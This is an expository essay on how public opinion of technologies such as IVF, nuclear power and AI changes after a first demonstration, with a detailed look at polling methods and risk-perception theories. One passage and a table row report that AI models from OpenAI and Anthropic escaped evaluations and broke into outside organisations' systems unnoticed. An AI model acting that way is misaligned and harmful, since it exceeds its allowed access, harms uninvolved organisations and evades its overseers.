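# How public attitudes to new technologies change after their first concrete demonstration

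## What counts as a first demonstration, and how opinion about it is measured

Most people first hear of a new technology as a proposal, a laboratory result or a piece of fiction. Then somebody uses it in the real world, and news of its success or failure reaches nearly everyone. Pollsters, political scientists and historians have studied how that event affects public opinion, mostly in a few cases: in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb), nuclear power, genetically modified food, vaccines, organ transplants and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

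Two of these cases suggest that people warm to a technology they see succeed and turn against one they see fail. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Within a fortnight 60% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that they favoured the procedure, as Kiefer reports in *Gallup Brain*. Eight months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania leaked radiation. In the Harris poll, Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants led those who opposed it by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards, according to *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, an article in the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

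Harris asked the public the same question before and after the accident, so 26 and 1 measure a change. Gallup's 60% comes from a single poll after the birth and measures only the level of support at that time. It doesn't show what Americans would have answered in June, so support for IVF may have risen sharply, stayed the same or fallen slightly that summer.

### Success, harm and gradual deployment

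A *first concrete demonstration* is the first widely known real-world use of a technology. The fertilisation of human eggs in laboratory dishes, years before Louise Brown's birth, does not qualify because it was a laboratory result. Pollsters can check whether an event is widely known. In Gallup's August 1978 survey, 93% of Americans had heard or read about the baby. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that awareness of Three Mile Island was 97% in France and 82% in Japan.

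A *demonstration of success* shows the technology doing what its promoters promised, as the birth of a healthy IVF baby did. A *demonstration of harm* is a widely known accident, failure or misuse that makes a feared risk concrete. Decades can separate the two. Nuclear plants had supplied electricity since the 1950s, but most Americans first saw a commercial reactor go badly wrong at Three Mile Island.

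People can also disagree about whether a demonstration succeeded or failed. Some Americans took comfort from Three Mile Island because nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while others thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. The first heart transplant is also hard to classify, because the operation worked but the patient died eighteen days later.

Some technologies have no distinct first demonstration. In *gradual deployment*, a technology enters ordinary life in many small steps, and most people could not name or date any of them. Genetically modified ingredients reached shops this way in the mid-1990s. This makes changes in opinion harder to study, because no single day divides opinion into before and after.

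| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Field trial of the Salk polio vaccine begins in the United States | Real-world use, outcome not yet known |
| April 1955 | Researchers announce that the vaccine works; the US government licenses it | Success |
| December 1967 | First human heart transplant, Cape Town | Success, though short-lived |
| 25 July 1978 | First IVF birth, England | Success |
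| 28 March 1979 | Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania | Harm |
| April 1986 | Chernobyl reactor explosion, Soviet Ukraine | Harm |
| Mid-1990s | Genetically modified foods reach shops | Gradual deployment |
| March 2011 | Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan | Harm |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT | Success, then gradual deployment |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents entered outside organisations' systems | Harm |

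The date in the last row needs explaining. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The rival developer Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Those break-ins went back to April, and the targets had not noticed them, as Moyo (2026) notes in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. A history of computer security would use the April date, but the public could react only after the disclosures in late July, so a poll from June 2026 counts as a "before" poll.

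### Approving, using and caring

"Public opinion" of a technology covers at least four things, which can change independently. *General approval* is the share of people who favour the technology's use in society. *Personal willingness* is the share who say they would use it themselves. *Salience* is how much the issue matters to people, whichever side they take. *Behaviour* is what people do, such as getting vaccinated, signing a donor card, or buying the product.

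People can approve of a technology and still be unwilling to buy it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans how a self-driving car should behave when it must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. In one of their six online surveys, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for the self-sacrificing car and 50 for one that always protected its passengers. They were happy for other people to own the self-sacrificing kind. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and none of them could have bought either car in 2015, so their answers are a poor forecast of sales. The surveys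 are still good evidence that "is this right?" and "would you have it?" are separate questions, and that comparing an answer to one with an answer to the other does not show whether opinion has changed.

Salience is easier to overlook. Suppose 40% of people oppose a technology both before and after an accident. A pollster who asked only whether people favour or oppose it would report no change, even if the opponents had barely thought about the subject before and now write to their representatives about it.

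Measuring behaviour avoids the need to word a question, but behaviour depends on more than opinion. Vaccination rates depend on supply and school rules as well as belief, and people may use a technology they dislike because their employer or friends use it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares polls that include one on AI from Quinnipiac University in March 2026, published under the heading that Americans' use of it "increases while views on it sour".

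### What a before-and-after comparison needs

Measuring a change in opinion first requires asking the same question each time. *Resources* looked at twelve questions from the months after Three Mile Island that linked new nuclear plants to some statement about safety, and found that opposition could shift by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the wording contained. That is larger than the whole fall in the Harris lead. Gallup's IVF question included reasons: people could oppose the procedure because it was "not natural", or favour it because it would let childless couples have a child. A later poll that left out the reasons could show a swing even if nobody had changed their mind. Even careful organisations change their wording. In 2021 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked how people felt about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and supplied a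 short definition. It now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and reports both as one trend. Answer options also affect the results. In Pew's 2026 survey 37% chose the middle answer, and a pollster who didn't offer one would have had to record those people some other way.

The samples have to be comparable too. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, whereas anyone can join an opt-in internet panel. In an extreme example from Roser, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth", but 3% did when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. If the opt-in poll had been taken before some event and Pew's after it, the event would appear to have changed the minds of about one in six young Americans.

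If the "before" poll was taken years earlier, the measured shift includes everything that changed between that poll and the event. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, was already rising in the months before the Three Mile Island accident. Researchers should poll soon after the event and again much later, because the part of the shift that remains after months or years, its *persistence*, may be a fraction of the initial shift. The Harris lead had fallen 25 points by April 1979, but it had recovered to 12 points by January 1980, leaving a net fall of 14.

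Two designs come closest to meeting these conditions. A *trend series* puts the same question to comparable samples at several dates, which shows whether opinion was already changing before the event. An *interrupted survey* is one that was already under way when the news broke, so some people happened to answer before it and others after. Both groups answer the same question within days of each other. However, people whom interviewers reach late can differ from those they reach early, and the survey usually ends too soon to show whether a change in opinion lasts.

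### Opinions made up on the spot

All of this assumes that people had an opinion before the event, but often they had none and answered the survey questions anyway. Survey researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions.

Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2009), in *Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies*, found that many Dutch people would grade a technology they had never heard of. In December 2004 they surveyed 327 people about six ways of producing energy while capturing the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. For each one, respondents said whether they had heard of it and then graded it from 1 to 10 or chose "no opinion". Some 91% had never heard of the most obscure technology, which retrieves methane by storing carbon dioxide in coal beds, yet 56% of the whole sample said they had never heard of it and then graded it. About twelve minutes later the researchers asked for the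 grades again. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was around 0.35, so the first grade accounted for only some 12% of the variation in the second.

The grades also changed easily. Between the two gradings, respondents read a little about why storing carbon dioxide is useful, and average grades rose for five of the six technologies. In a second survey a year later, respondents did a mildly annoying, unrelated task instead of the reading, and grades for four of the six slipped. If such a task can change opinion of a technology, a week of headlines surely can too, and the change need not mean much.

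How many people give an opinion on something that doesn't exist depends on how the question is asked. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that do not exist. The share was much higher in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,288 Germans online whether they had a mostly positive or mostly negative view of various institutions, six of which were invented. Among respondents who saw no "don't know" button, about 85% gave a view of the fictitious "Environmental Court", and 69% viewed it positively, a larger share than viewed IVF positively in 1978. Among the random half who saw the button, about 63% gave a view.

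Researchers disagree about how people arrive at such answers. The American political scientist Philip Converse thought in the 1960s that people in effect flip a mental coin. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser objected in 1980 that nearly two-thirds of their respondents supported an imaginary "Agricultural Trade Act", whereas coin flips would have split about evenly. They proposed that people guess from the name what the thing is and then give a sincere opinion of their guess. The German data fit a mixture of the two explanations. The uninformative name "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation" drew far fewer opinions than the Environmental Court did, so people were using the names. But quicker answers were more likely to be pseudo-opinions, which suggests that people were not guessing carefully.

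The dispute matters for first demonstrations because most people know little about a technology before one happens. If they answer at random, the "before" measurement is noise. If they guess from the name, it measures how they feel about the words "nuclear" or "test-tube", or about new inventions in general. In either case, some of the apparent change of mind after the event is people forming a view for the first time. Pollsters can reduce this problem by offering "don't know" at every date and asking who has heard of the subject. Daamen and colleagues prefer to give respondents balanced expert information first, which produces steadier opinions, but not the ones the public currently holds.

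### How large a change has to be

Even with a perfect question, two random samples from an unchanged population will differ by luck. The *margin of error* of a single poll is the range within which its result should fall, relative to the true figure, 95 times in 100. For about 1,000 people it is roughly 3 points. The margin for the difference between two polls is larger. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the formula:

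margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving a certain answer in the two polls, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed. Each fraction is the variance of one poll's result. Because the samples are independent, the variances add. The square root of their sum is the standard error of the change, and 95% of chance results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true change. If the two polls have equal margins of error, the margin for the change is 1.41 times as large, though people often assume it is double.

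In an invented example, 48% of 1,000 adults favour a new technology in May. An accident happens in June, and 43% of another 1,000 adults favour the technology in July. The sampling variance is 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000, or 0.0002496, for the first poll and 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,000, or 0.0002451, for the second. These sum to 0.0004947. The square root is 0.0222, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.0436, or 4.4 points. The 5-point fall in support is slightly larger than chance alone would normally produce.

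Nearly all pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, sex and so on. Weighting makes results less precise, and the *design effect* measures by how much. The margin of error grows by the square root of that number. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) reports an average design effect of 1.42 in a run of the network's own telephone polls. In the invented case, a design effect of that size would raise the margin from 4.4 points to 5.2, and the 5-point fall would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

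Changes in a lead have an even wider margin of error, since each person who switches sides moves the lead by two. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of plus or minus 8 points for the change in the lead between two polls that each have a 3-point margin. The 25-point fall after Three Mile Island is well outside that range. Many reported shifts in opinion are within it, and for those, several polls moving in the same direction are better evidence than any single pair.

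The formula accounts only for sampling error. It does not apply to opt-in panels, because nobody knows the chance that a given person would join one. It also does not account for changes in question wording. If the July poll in the invented example had dropped a phrase about safety, a 15-point fall could easily pass the test and still have nothing to do with the accident.

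## Theories of why a demonstration should change minds

Good polls can establish that opinion moved after an event, but they seldom show why, which matters for predicting the effect of the next event. Psychologists, sociologists and journalists have proposed several explanations, which conflict on basic points, such as whether people come to like a technology as they see more of it. Many were first proposed to explain controversies that had already happened, which is easy to do. Testing them requires deciding beforehand which poll results would count against them.

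### Familiarity

Ronald Bailey, an American science journalist, thinks that people recoil from a new technology while it is strange and embrace it once they have seen it work. He calls this the "yuck-to-yippee arc" in Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. He writes that IVF research horrified the public until a healthy baby girl was born, and that people then came to approve of it. In a later Reason article, *If People Could Genetically Modify Their Children to Be Smarter, Would They?*, he lists the stages as revulsion, fascination, acceptance and finally mandates.

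Bailey supports this with the history of other reproductive technologies. An American law of 1873 made trading in contraceptives punishable by up to five years of hard labour, but in a 2010 Harris poll 86% of Americans thought the availability of the birth control pill was good for society. In 1958 the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to make artificial insemination by donor a crime, yet by 1976 as many as 500,000 American children had been conceived with donor sperm. Bailey expects people to accept the first healthy human clone too, and eventually the genetic enhancement of children.

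Bailey's cases are all technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often disgust gives way. It is also unclear how many people felt that disgust, because apart from a 1969 Harris poll on IVF, his evidence of early hostility comes mostly from laws, courts and clergymen. According to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*, the loud opposition to IVF in the 1970s did not represent public opinion as a whole. If that is right, the birth of Louise Brown may have revealed support that already existed.

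The idea that familiarity increases support has been properly tested on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the mid-2000s the few people who had heard of it liked it, and some researchers inferred that others would too once they learned more. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a neutral definition. In this group, 81% of people who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of those who knew little or nothing. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on the benefits and another on the risks. On a four-point scale where higher scores mean more benefit relative to risk, the two groups' averages were almost the same, at 2.66 without the extra paragraphs and 2.65 with them.

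Information had not made people like nanotechnology more. The researchers concluded that some people are inclined both to learn about nanotechnology and to like it. The people who knew about it also worried less than others about guns, mad cow disease and genetically modified food, which reading about nanotechnology could hardly have caused. The experiment is a limited test of Bailey's argument because participants read two paragraphs of text and did not see nanotechnology do anything, let alone produce a result as concrete as a healthy baby.

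Studies of chatbots come closer to real use, and they repeat the pattern. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* that people who had used ChatGPT were more likely to move from indecision about AI in healthcare to seeing benefits. But those people had chosen to use it, as the nanotechnology enthusiasts had chosen to read up, and broader scepticism grew over the same period. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues removed that choice in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, an experiment run in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot, which affected narrower sentiments but not sentiment about AI as a whole. A single short chat reveals little about the effect of daily use over years. Over that longer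 span, Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI in the United States improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, a reversal that Bailey's arc does not account for.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and the accident as a signal

The American psychologist Paul Slovic made accidents central, whereas Bailey says little about them. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he reported that the number of deaths only partly explains why people fear one hazard more than another. When people rate hazards on many qualities, the ratings fall along two main dimensions. *Dread* is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. *Unfamiliarity* is high for hazards that seem new, invisible and poorly understood, or whose harm appears only after a delay. Nuclear power scores high on both. Driving kills far more people, but drivers know the risk and feel that they control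 it.

The two dimensions help to explain why a small accident can alarm people more than a large one. Slovic argued that the public treats an accident as information about what may come next, and he called the amount of this information its *signal value*. A train wreck that kills many people changes few minds, because everybody knows that trains sometimes crash. But most people have little to judge a reactor or a genetics laboratory by, so after even a minor accident at one, they may conclude that the people in charge don't understand the technology or can't control it, and that worse will follow. Those who hope that a limited AI incident will serve as a "warning shot" are counting on the same inference.

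If Slovic is right, the death toll should be a poor predictor of how far opinion moves, and the novelty of the technology a better one. A first accident should also change opinion more than a similar second one, because people learn less from the second. Testing this requires knowing how unfamiliar the technology seemed beforehand, but most polls ask only whether people are for or against it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, is more useful because it asks separately whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and how predictable its consequences are, both on seven-point scales.

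Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested one part of this idea, that people generalise from a single bad event. They gave 720 Americans a story about either a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. People who read the bad version thought worse of the assistant and of chatbot or human assistants in general, and the effect was similar for chatbots and humans. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs" or "humans" as a whole. Ezal's bad behaviour lowered ratings of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but did not lower ratings of humans when Ezal was human.

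Slovic would expect this, because people know many other people, so one who behaves badly tells them little about the rest. Manoli and colleagues suggest a slightly different reason, that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues on government welfare programmes, in which an AI's mistake lowered opinions of other AIs more than a person's mistake lowered opinions of other people. All these experiments used invented stories and recorded reactions immediately. They make it plausible that one incident can lower opinions of a whole technology, but they don't show how long the effect lasts.

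### How an event grows or shrinks on its way to the public

Most people hear about a reactor accident from others. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes that the news changes on its way to them. It borrows from communications theory the image of a signal passing through relay stations, which in this case are scientists, public agencies, the news media, campaigners, and friends and neighbours. Each selects part of what it receives, attaches a meaning to it and passes on a changed message. The public reaction can therefore be much bigger than the physical harm (amplification) or much smaller (attenuation). The paper's main example of amplification is Three Mile Island. Its examples of attenuation are indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which harm many people but worry few.

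"The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) names four features of information that affect how the public responds to a risk: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it evokes. One report during the Three Mile Island accident, that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days, was dramatic in itself. Nuclear energy also brings mushroom clouds to mind, whereas solar power suggests warmth.

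The public's reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules. Political scientists call an event that opens the way to such rules a "focusing event" and the favourable period after it a "regulatory window". Some effects of the reaction reach people who had nothing to do with the event. After Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including French-made cheese, fell by more than 25%.

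As a theory, amplification can fit any outcome. If the public reacts strongly, the stations amplified the risk, and if it doesn't, they attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this, and offered a "fledgling conceptual framework" whose predictive power remained to be seen. Testing it requires measuring amplification separately from opinion, for instance by counting news stories, and then checking whether events with more coverage and more public dispute among experts moved opinion further than other events with similar physical harm. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, partly does this. It combined physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions to explain social and economic impacts, and found that amplification was systematically related to characteristics of the risk. So the process isn't arbitrary, though economic impacts are not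 a measure of public opinion.

Researchers have begun to apply the framework to AI. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact, and related the users' sense of risk to how they saw the media and the government. A survey like this can show that worried people see the media in a certain way, but it can't easily show whether the coverage or the worry came first.

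Amplification also conflicts with Bailey's arc on the effect of contact. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring claims can cancel out frightening ones, even in balanced coverage, so more news about a technology could mean more fear even if much of the news is good. But they noted that direct experience can either reassure people, as driving does, or alarm them, as floods do. The two theories conflict less if using a technology and reading about it count as different kinds of contact. Using a technology without mishap may well calm people, while reading about it every day may not. A poll that measures only how much people have "heard about" a technology doesn't separate the two.

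### Trust, and what people already think

Most people have to rely on engineers and regulators to keep a technology safe. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that distrust was at the centre of many conflicts over risk. His research on nuclear power found that bad events lowered people's self-reported trust much more than good events raised it. He called this the *asymmetry principle*, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. The principle seems reasonable, if only because newspapers have nothing to report when a plant runs safely for a year. If support follows trust, polls should show support falling further after an accident than it rises after a success, and taking longer to recover. But trust in the managers of a technology is not the same as approval of the technology, since somebody who distrusts the electricity company may still want the electricity.

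People's prior views could also explain Slovic's finding. People who already dislike a technology will take bad news about it seriously and dismiss good news, so a sample full of opponents would show an asymmetry even if nobody had a general bias towards bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tried to separate the two explanations with a survey of 396 people in Britain, where most people opposed genetically modified food. Overall, bad events affected trust more than good ones, as Slovic had found. But participants with clear views, whether for or against, interpreted events in line with those views. Bad events had the greater effect only among people with views in the middle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly found, in two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, that both the kind of news and people's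 initial trust made a difference.

The split between decided and undecided people matters most for first demonstrations, because many of the answers pollsters collect beforehand are pseudo-opinions, given by people who have no real view. Bad news should affect these people most. Decades later, when most people have taken a side, another accident should have less effect and mainly confirm what each side already believed.

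People can divide in this way even over a technology they have never heard of, because they already have values. Braman and colleagues sorted their participants by whether they preferred hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first. Without the extra paragraphs, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians rated nanotechnology about the same, at 2.65 and 2.73. Among those who read the paragraphs, the scores were 2.81 and 2.57, so the groups had moved in opposite directions, which the overall average hid. The gap is modest, and it rests on about 350 readers split among four groups and on one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach. The journal version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), nonetheless reported "strong evidence" that such values shape attitudes. To detect such a split, a pollster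 has to publish results by group, and preferably ask how strongly people hold their views.

### Whether the user gains

The British social psychologist George Gaskell emphasized usefulness, whereas the theories above mostly concern fear. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), he reported a 1999 survey in which 16,082 people judged whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The less useful an application seemed, the riskier it seemed and the less people supported it. Respondents liked genetic tests and medicines made with modified bacteria, and opposed genetically modified food. Gaskell called usefulness a precondition for support and the "Achilles heel" of the first modified foods, which offered shoppers no benefit they could notice.

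He called people who saw a risk but supported the technology anyway risk-tolerant supporters. Among respondents whose answers fitted one of the common patterns, they made up 47% for medicines, more than the 40% who supported medicines and saw no risk. For food they made up only 25%, and 53% were opponents. Even among supporters of modified food, 31% of the outright supporters and 41% of the risk-tolerant ones agreed that they dreaded the idea of it. On this view, a demonstration can win people over without making them feel safer, as long as it shows them what they would gain.

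The survey can't show whether people dislike modified food because they think it is useless, or call it useless because they already dislike it for some other reason. Asking people again after showing them a useful version would give better evidence. It would also help to measure general approval separately from people's willingness to use a technology themselves, because a technology can benefit society without benefiting the buyer, as with the self-sacrificing car.

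### Predictions to check against the record

Several of these explanations could be true at once, for different technologies or different people. Each still implies something that polls could contradict:

- **Familiarity.** General approval rises after a demonstration of success and keeps rising as more people use the technology. A trend series that stays flat or falls while use grows would count against this.
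- **Signal value.** An accident moves opinion more when the technology is new and poorly understood, even if few people die, and a first accident moves it more than a similar later one.
- **Social amplification.** Of two accidents that do similar physical harm, the one with heavier coverage and more open dispute among experts causes the larger shift.
- **Asymmetry of trust.** Support falls further after a demonstration of harm than it rises after a demonstration of success, and the fall has greater persistence. The effect is strongest among the undecided.
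- **Prior views.** The average barely moves after an event, while supporters and opponents, or groups with different values, move apart.
- **Perceived benefit.** Approval rises for uses that visibly help the user and stays low for uses that don't, even where people think both are risky.

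## Isolated polls before and after: IVF

Bailey's account of disgust turning into approval relies on IVF more than on any other technology, and his evidence for IVF is two polls. He writes in Reason that a 1969 Harris poll found that a majority of Americans believed test-tube babies were "against God's will". In 1978, soon after Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found 60% in favour of the method. Together, the polls suggest that the birth of one healthy baby changed the minds of tens of millions of people.

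The American journalist Robin Marantz Henig tells the same story in a 2004 history of IVF. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of that book, reports that in 1969 more than half of American adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood went against God's will and would "encourage promiscuity". Weber adds that in 1978, 60% of respondents to "the same poll" wanted IVF to be available to anyone who asked for it.

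Harris ran the 1969 survey for *Life* magazine, while the 60% came from a Gallup poll. Gallup asked about an operation that let a husband and wife have a child of their own, not whether anyone who wanted IVF should have it. When Harris asked American women in August 1978 who should have access, only 22% would have given it to single women who were unable to have children.

### What "against God's will" measures

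Neither Bailey nor Weber gives the exact share in 1969, the full question or the number of people interviewed. More importantly, neither mentions a 1969 question about whether people approved of IVF, which would be needed for a comparison with Gallup's 60%.

The two answers are compatible, because some people think IVF is against God's will and would still let an infertile couple use it. If 55% of Americans held the religious objection and 60% favoured the operation on the same day, only 15% would need to hold both views. That much overlap is plausible, since Gallup found in 1978 that people who had been to church in the past week favoured IVF by 51% to 35%, and Catholics favoured it by 56% to 32% although their church called it illicit.

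In CNN/Time's *Human and animal cloning* (1997), a poll of 1,005 American adults, 93% thought cloning humans was a bad idea, while 74% thought it was against God's will. A researcher who had asked the religious question one year and the other question the next would have found a 19-point rise in opposition even if nobody had changed their mind. For IVF in 1969, the religious question may instead have given the higher figure for opposition, because people who had never considered the matter could agree with a familiar phrase.

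Harris's 1978 survey supports that suspicion. Interviewers asked women who disapproved of IVF to explain why in their own words, and 30% of them gave moral or religious reasons. Since 24% of all the women disapproved, that is about 7% of the sample. Some of the gap between 7% and "more than half" may reflect a real change over nine years, but a pollster who reads out "against God's will" suggests the objection to everyone, whereas the women in 1978 had to think of it themselves.

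### Before 1978, few people had a view to reverse

Another survey from before the birth suggests that "test-tube baby" meant something different at the time. In June 1974 a journal for Christians working in science printed a questionnaire on medical ethics, and readers mailed back their answers. One question was whether it was ethical to "develop human life outside of the uterine environment (test tube babies)". *Responses to the Opinion Poll Questionnaire on Medical Ethics* (Albert, 1975) reports an average answer of 1.15 on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). The respondents included biology students and staff at a Christian college, so they don't represent the American public.

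The respondents' comments are more useful than their score. One would allow the procedure only if a woman could not carry the child herself, which suggests that this person pictured a pregnancy in the laboratory. Another had no objection if a healthy baby could be produced, but thought that very unlikely. Louise Brown's birth addressed both concerns, since she had spent about nine months in her mother's womb and was healthy. So even if Harris had repeated its 1969 question after the birth, many respondents would have been judging a different procedure from the one they had pictured before.

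It is also doubtful that most Americans had pictured anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report to Congress that covered IVF, found that the loudest criticism came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and not yet, "in a concerted fashion", from the general public. It did not attribute this to a lack of press coverage, which had been plentiful. The letter accompanying the report described widespread public concern but cited no poll to support this.

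The sociologist Bernard Barber said that concern about IVF before 1978 had been limited to "small and knowledgeable elites". Even the *Hastings Center Report*, a journal that brought bioethics to a wider readership, had published no article on human IVF in the eight years from 1970. Barber thought the public took notice only when newspapers announced that Lesley Brown was about to give birth. His statement appears in the appendix to *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), which the Ethics Advisory Board prepared for the US health department.

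Barber wanted the government to allow IVF research, so he had a motive to say that ordinary people had not been alarmed. But if he was even roughly right, many of the people Harris polled in 1969 first heard of the idea from the interviewer, and their answers were pseudo-opinions of the kind that Daamen and colleagues recorded. In that case, the birth led people to form opinions more than it reversed opinions they already held.

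### Two polls in the same week

In August 1978, within two weeks of the first IVF birth, Gallup and Harris both polled Americans about the procedure. The appendix reprints Gallup's tables and Harris's summary, and the differences between them show how much a result depends on the question asked.

According to Kiefer, Gallup interviewed 2,684 adults between 4 and 7 August. Among the 93% who had heard of the baby, 42% could explain fully and correctly how the doctors had done it. The interviewer then described the operation to everyone, including the fact that the embryo "grew inside the woman and was born like other babies", and offered one reason to oppose it and one to favour it. After this, 60% were in favour, 27% were opposed (28% according to Kiefer) and 13% had no opinion. Asked whether they would have the operation if they wanted a child and could not otherwise conceive, 53% said they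 would and 36% said they would not. Of those who favoured the operation, 11% would have refused it for themselves.

Gallup found that 75% of the people who could explain the operation favoured it, against 53% of those who could not, and concluded that understanding was the key. The tables don't show that understanding caused approval. Among people with a college education, 74% were in favour, compared with 30% of those who had only been to grade school, 51% of whom were opposed. Educated people were more likely both to follow the news and to approve, much as people who knew about nanotechnology in Braman and colleagues' study were already inclined to like it.

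Harris telephoned 1,501 women for *Parents Magazine* on 4–6 August and found that 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Among the women in Gallup's sample, the figures were 61%, 29% and 10%. The two firms were polling in the same week, so no event can explain the 9-point difference in support. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error for the difference would be about 4 points even if Gallup interviewed only 750 women. The most likely cause is that Gallup described a successful case and asked people which of two views was closer to their own, which pushed the undecided to choose.

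The rest of Harris's survey shows how many different levels of "support" one sample can contain.

| Question put to the same women, August 1978 | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should married couples who can't otherwise have children be able to use it? | 85% | not given |
| Do you approve of the procedure? | 52% | 24% |
| Would you consider using it if you could not have a baby? | 48% | 44% |
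| Should doctors be allowed to discard the extra embryos? | 45% | 40% |
| Should federal money pay for research? | 42% | 50% |
| Should it be available now, before more testing for birth defects? | 24% | 63% |

A writer could quote the 85% to show that Americans embraced IVF, or the 63% who would have prohibited it until further tests to show that they were wary. Compared with the 1969 poll, the first figure suggests a large reversal and the second hardly any. Most of these women sympathised with married couples who could not conceive, and most also wanted doctors to wait. If they had trouble having a baby themselves, 57% would have preferred to adopt.

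### Was there ever a revulsion to overcome?

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against human cloning and inheritable genetic modification, thinks the public never had to get used to IVF, because it greeted Louise Brown with "fascination and approval". People who defend cloning and "designer babies" often say that it did, and that it will get used to these technologies too.

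The Center and Bailey each have a motive for their opposing claims. The Center is right on the narrow point, because both August polls found more support than opposition within days of the birth. But its evidence is Gallup's poll, which was taken after the birth, so people may have dreaded test-tube babies beforehand and then changed their minds.

The Conversation makes a milder version of the reversal claim, about the decades after the birth. It compares the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 because it was "not natural" with the 12% who told Pew in 2013 that they considered it morally wrong, and calls the difference a significant decrease. Again the questions differ. Pew also let people say that IVF was not a moral issue, and 46% did. Some of them might have picked "not natural" if they had been given Gallup's choice.

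### The baby that newspapers and television presented

The people polled in August 1978 had received a particular version of the event from newspapers and broadcasters, which Kasperson and colleagues would call relay stations. Most British coverage was cheerful. According to *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, the British press treated the birth as a story of one couple's happiness. Journalists could have written about the technique and its possible applications, or drawn attention to John Brown's earlier marriage or the document in which the couple agreed to an abortion if tests found an abnormality. The *Daily Mail*, which had a record of disapproving of abortion, was well placed to object.

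The same paper had bought the story, for $570,000 by the Center's account. According to *A Baby Named Louise*, the contract with its publisher promised the full sum only if the baby was not "significantly malformed or mentally retarded". Doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days. A Thames Television documentary, *To Mrs Brown… A Daughter*, also showed her naked so viewers could see that nobody was hiding a defect.

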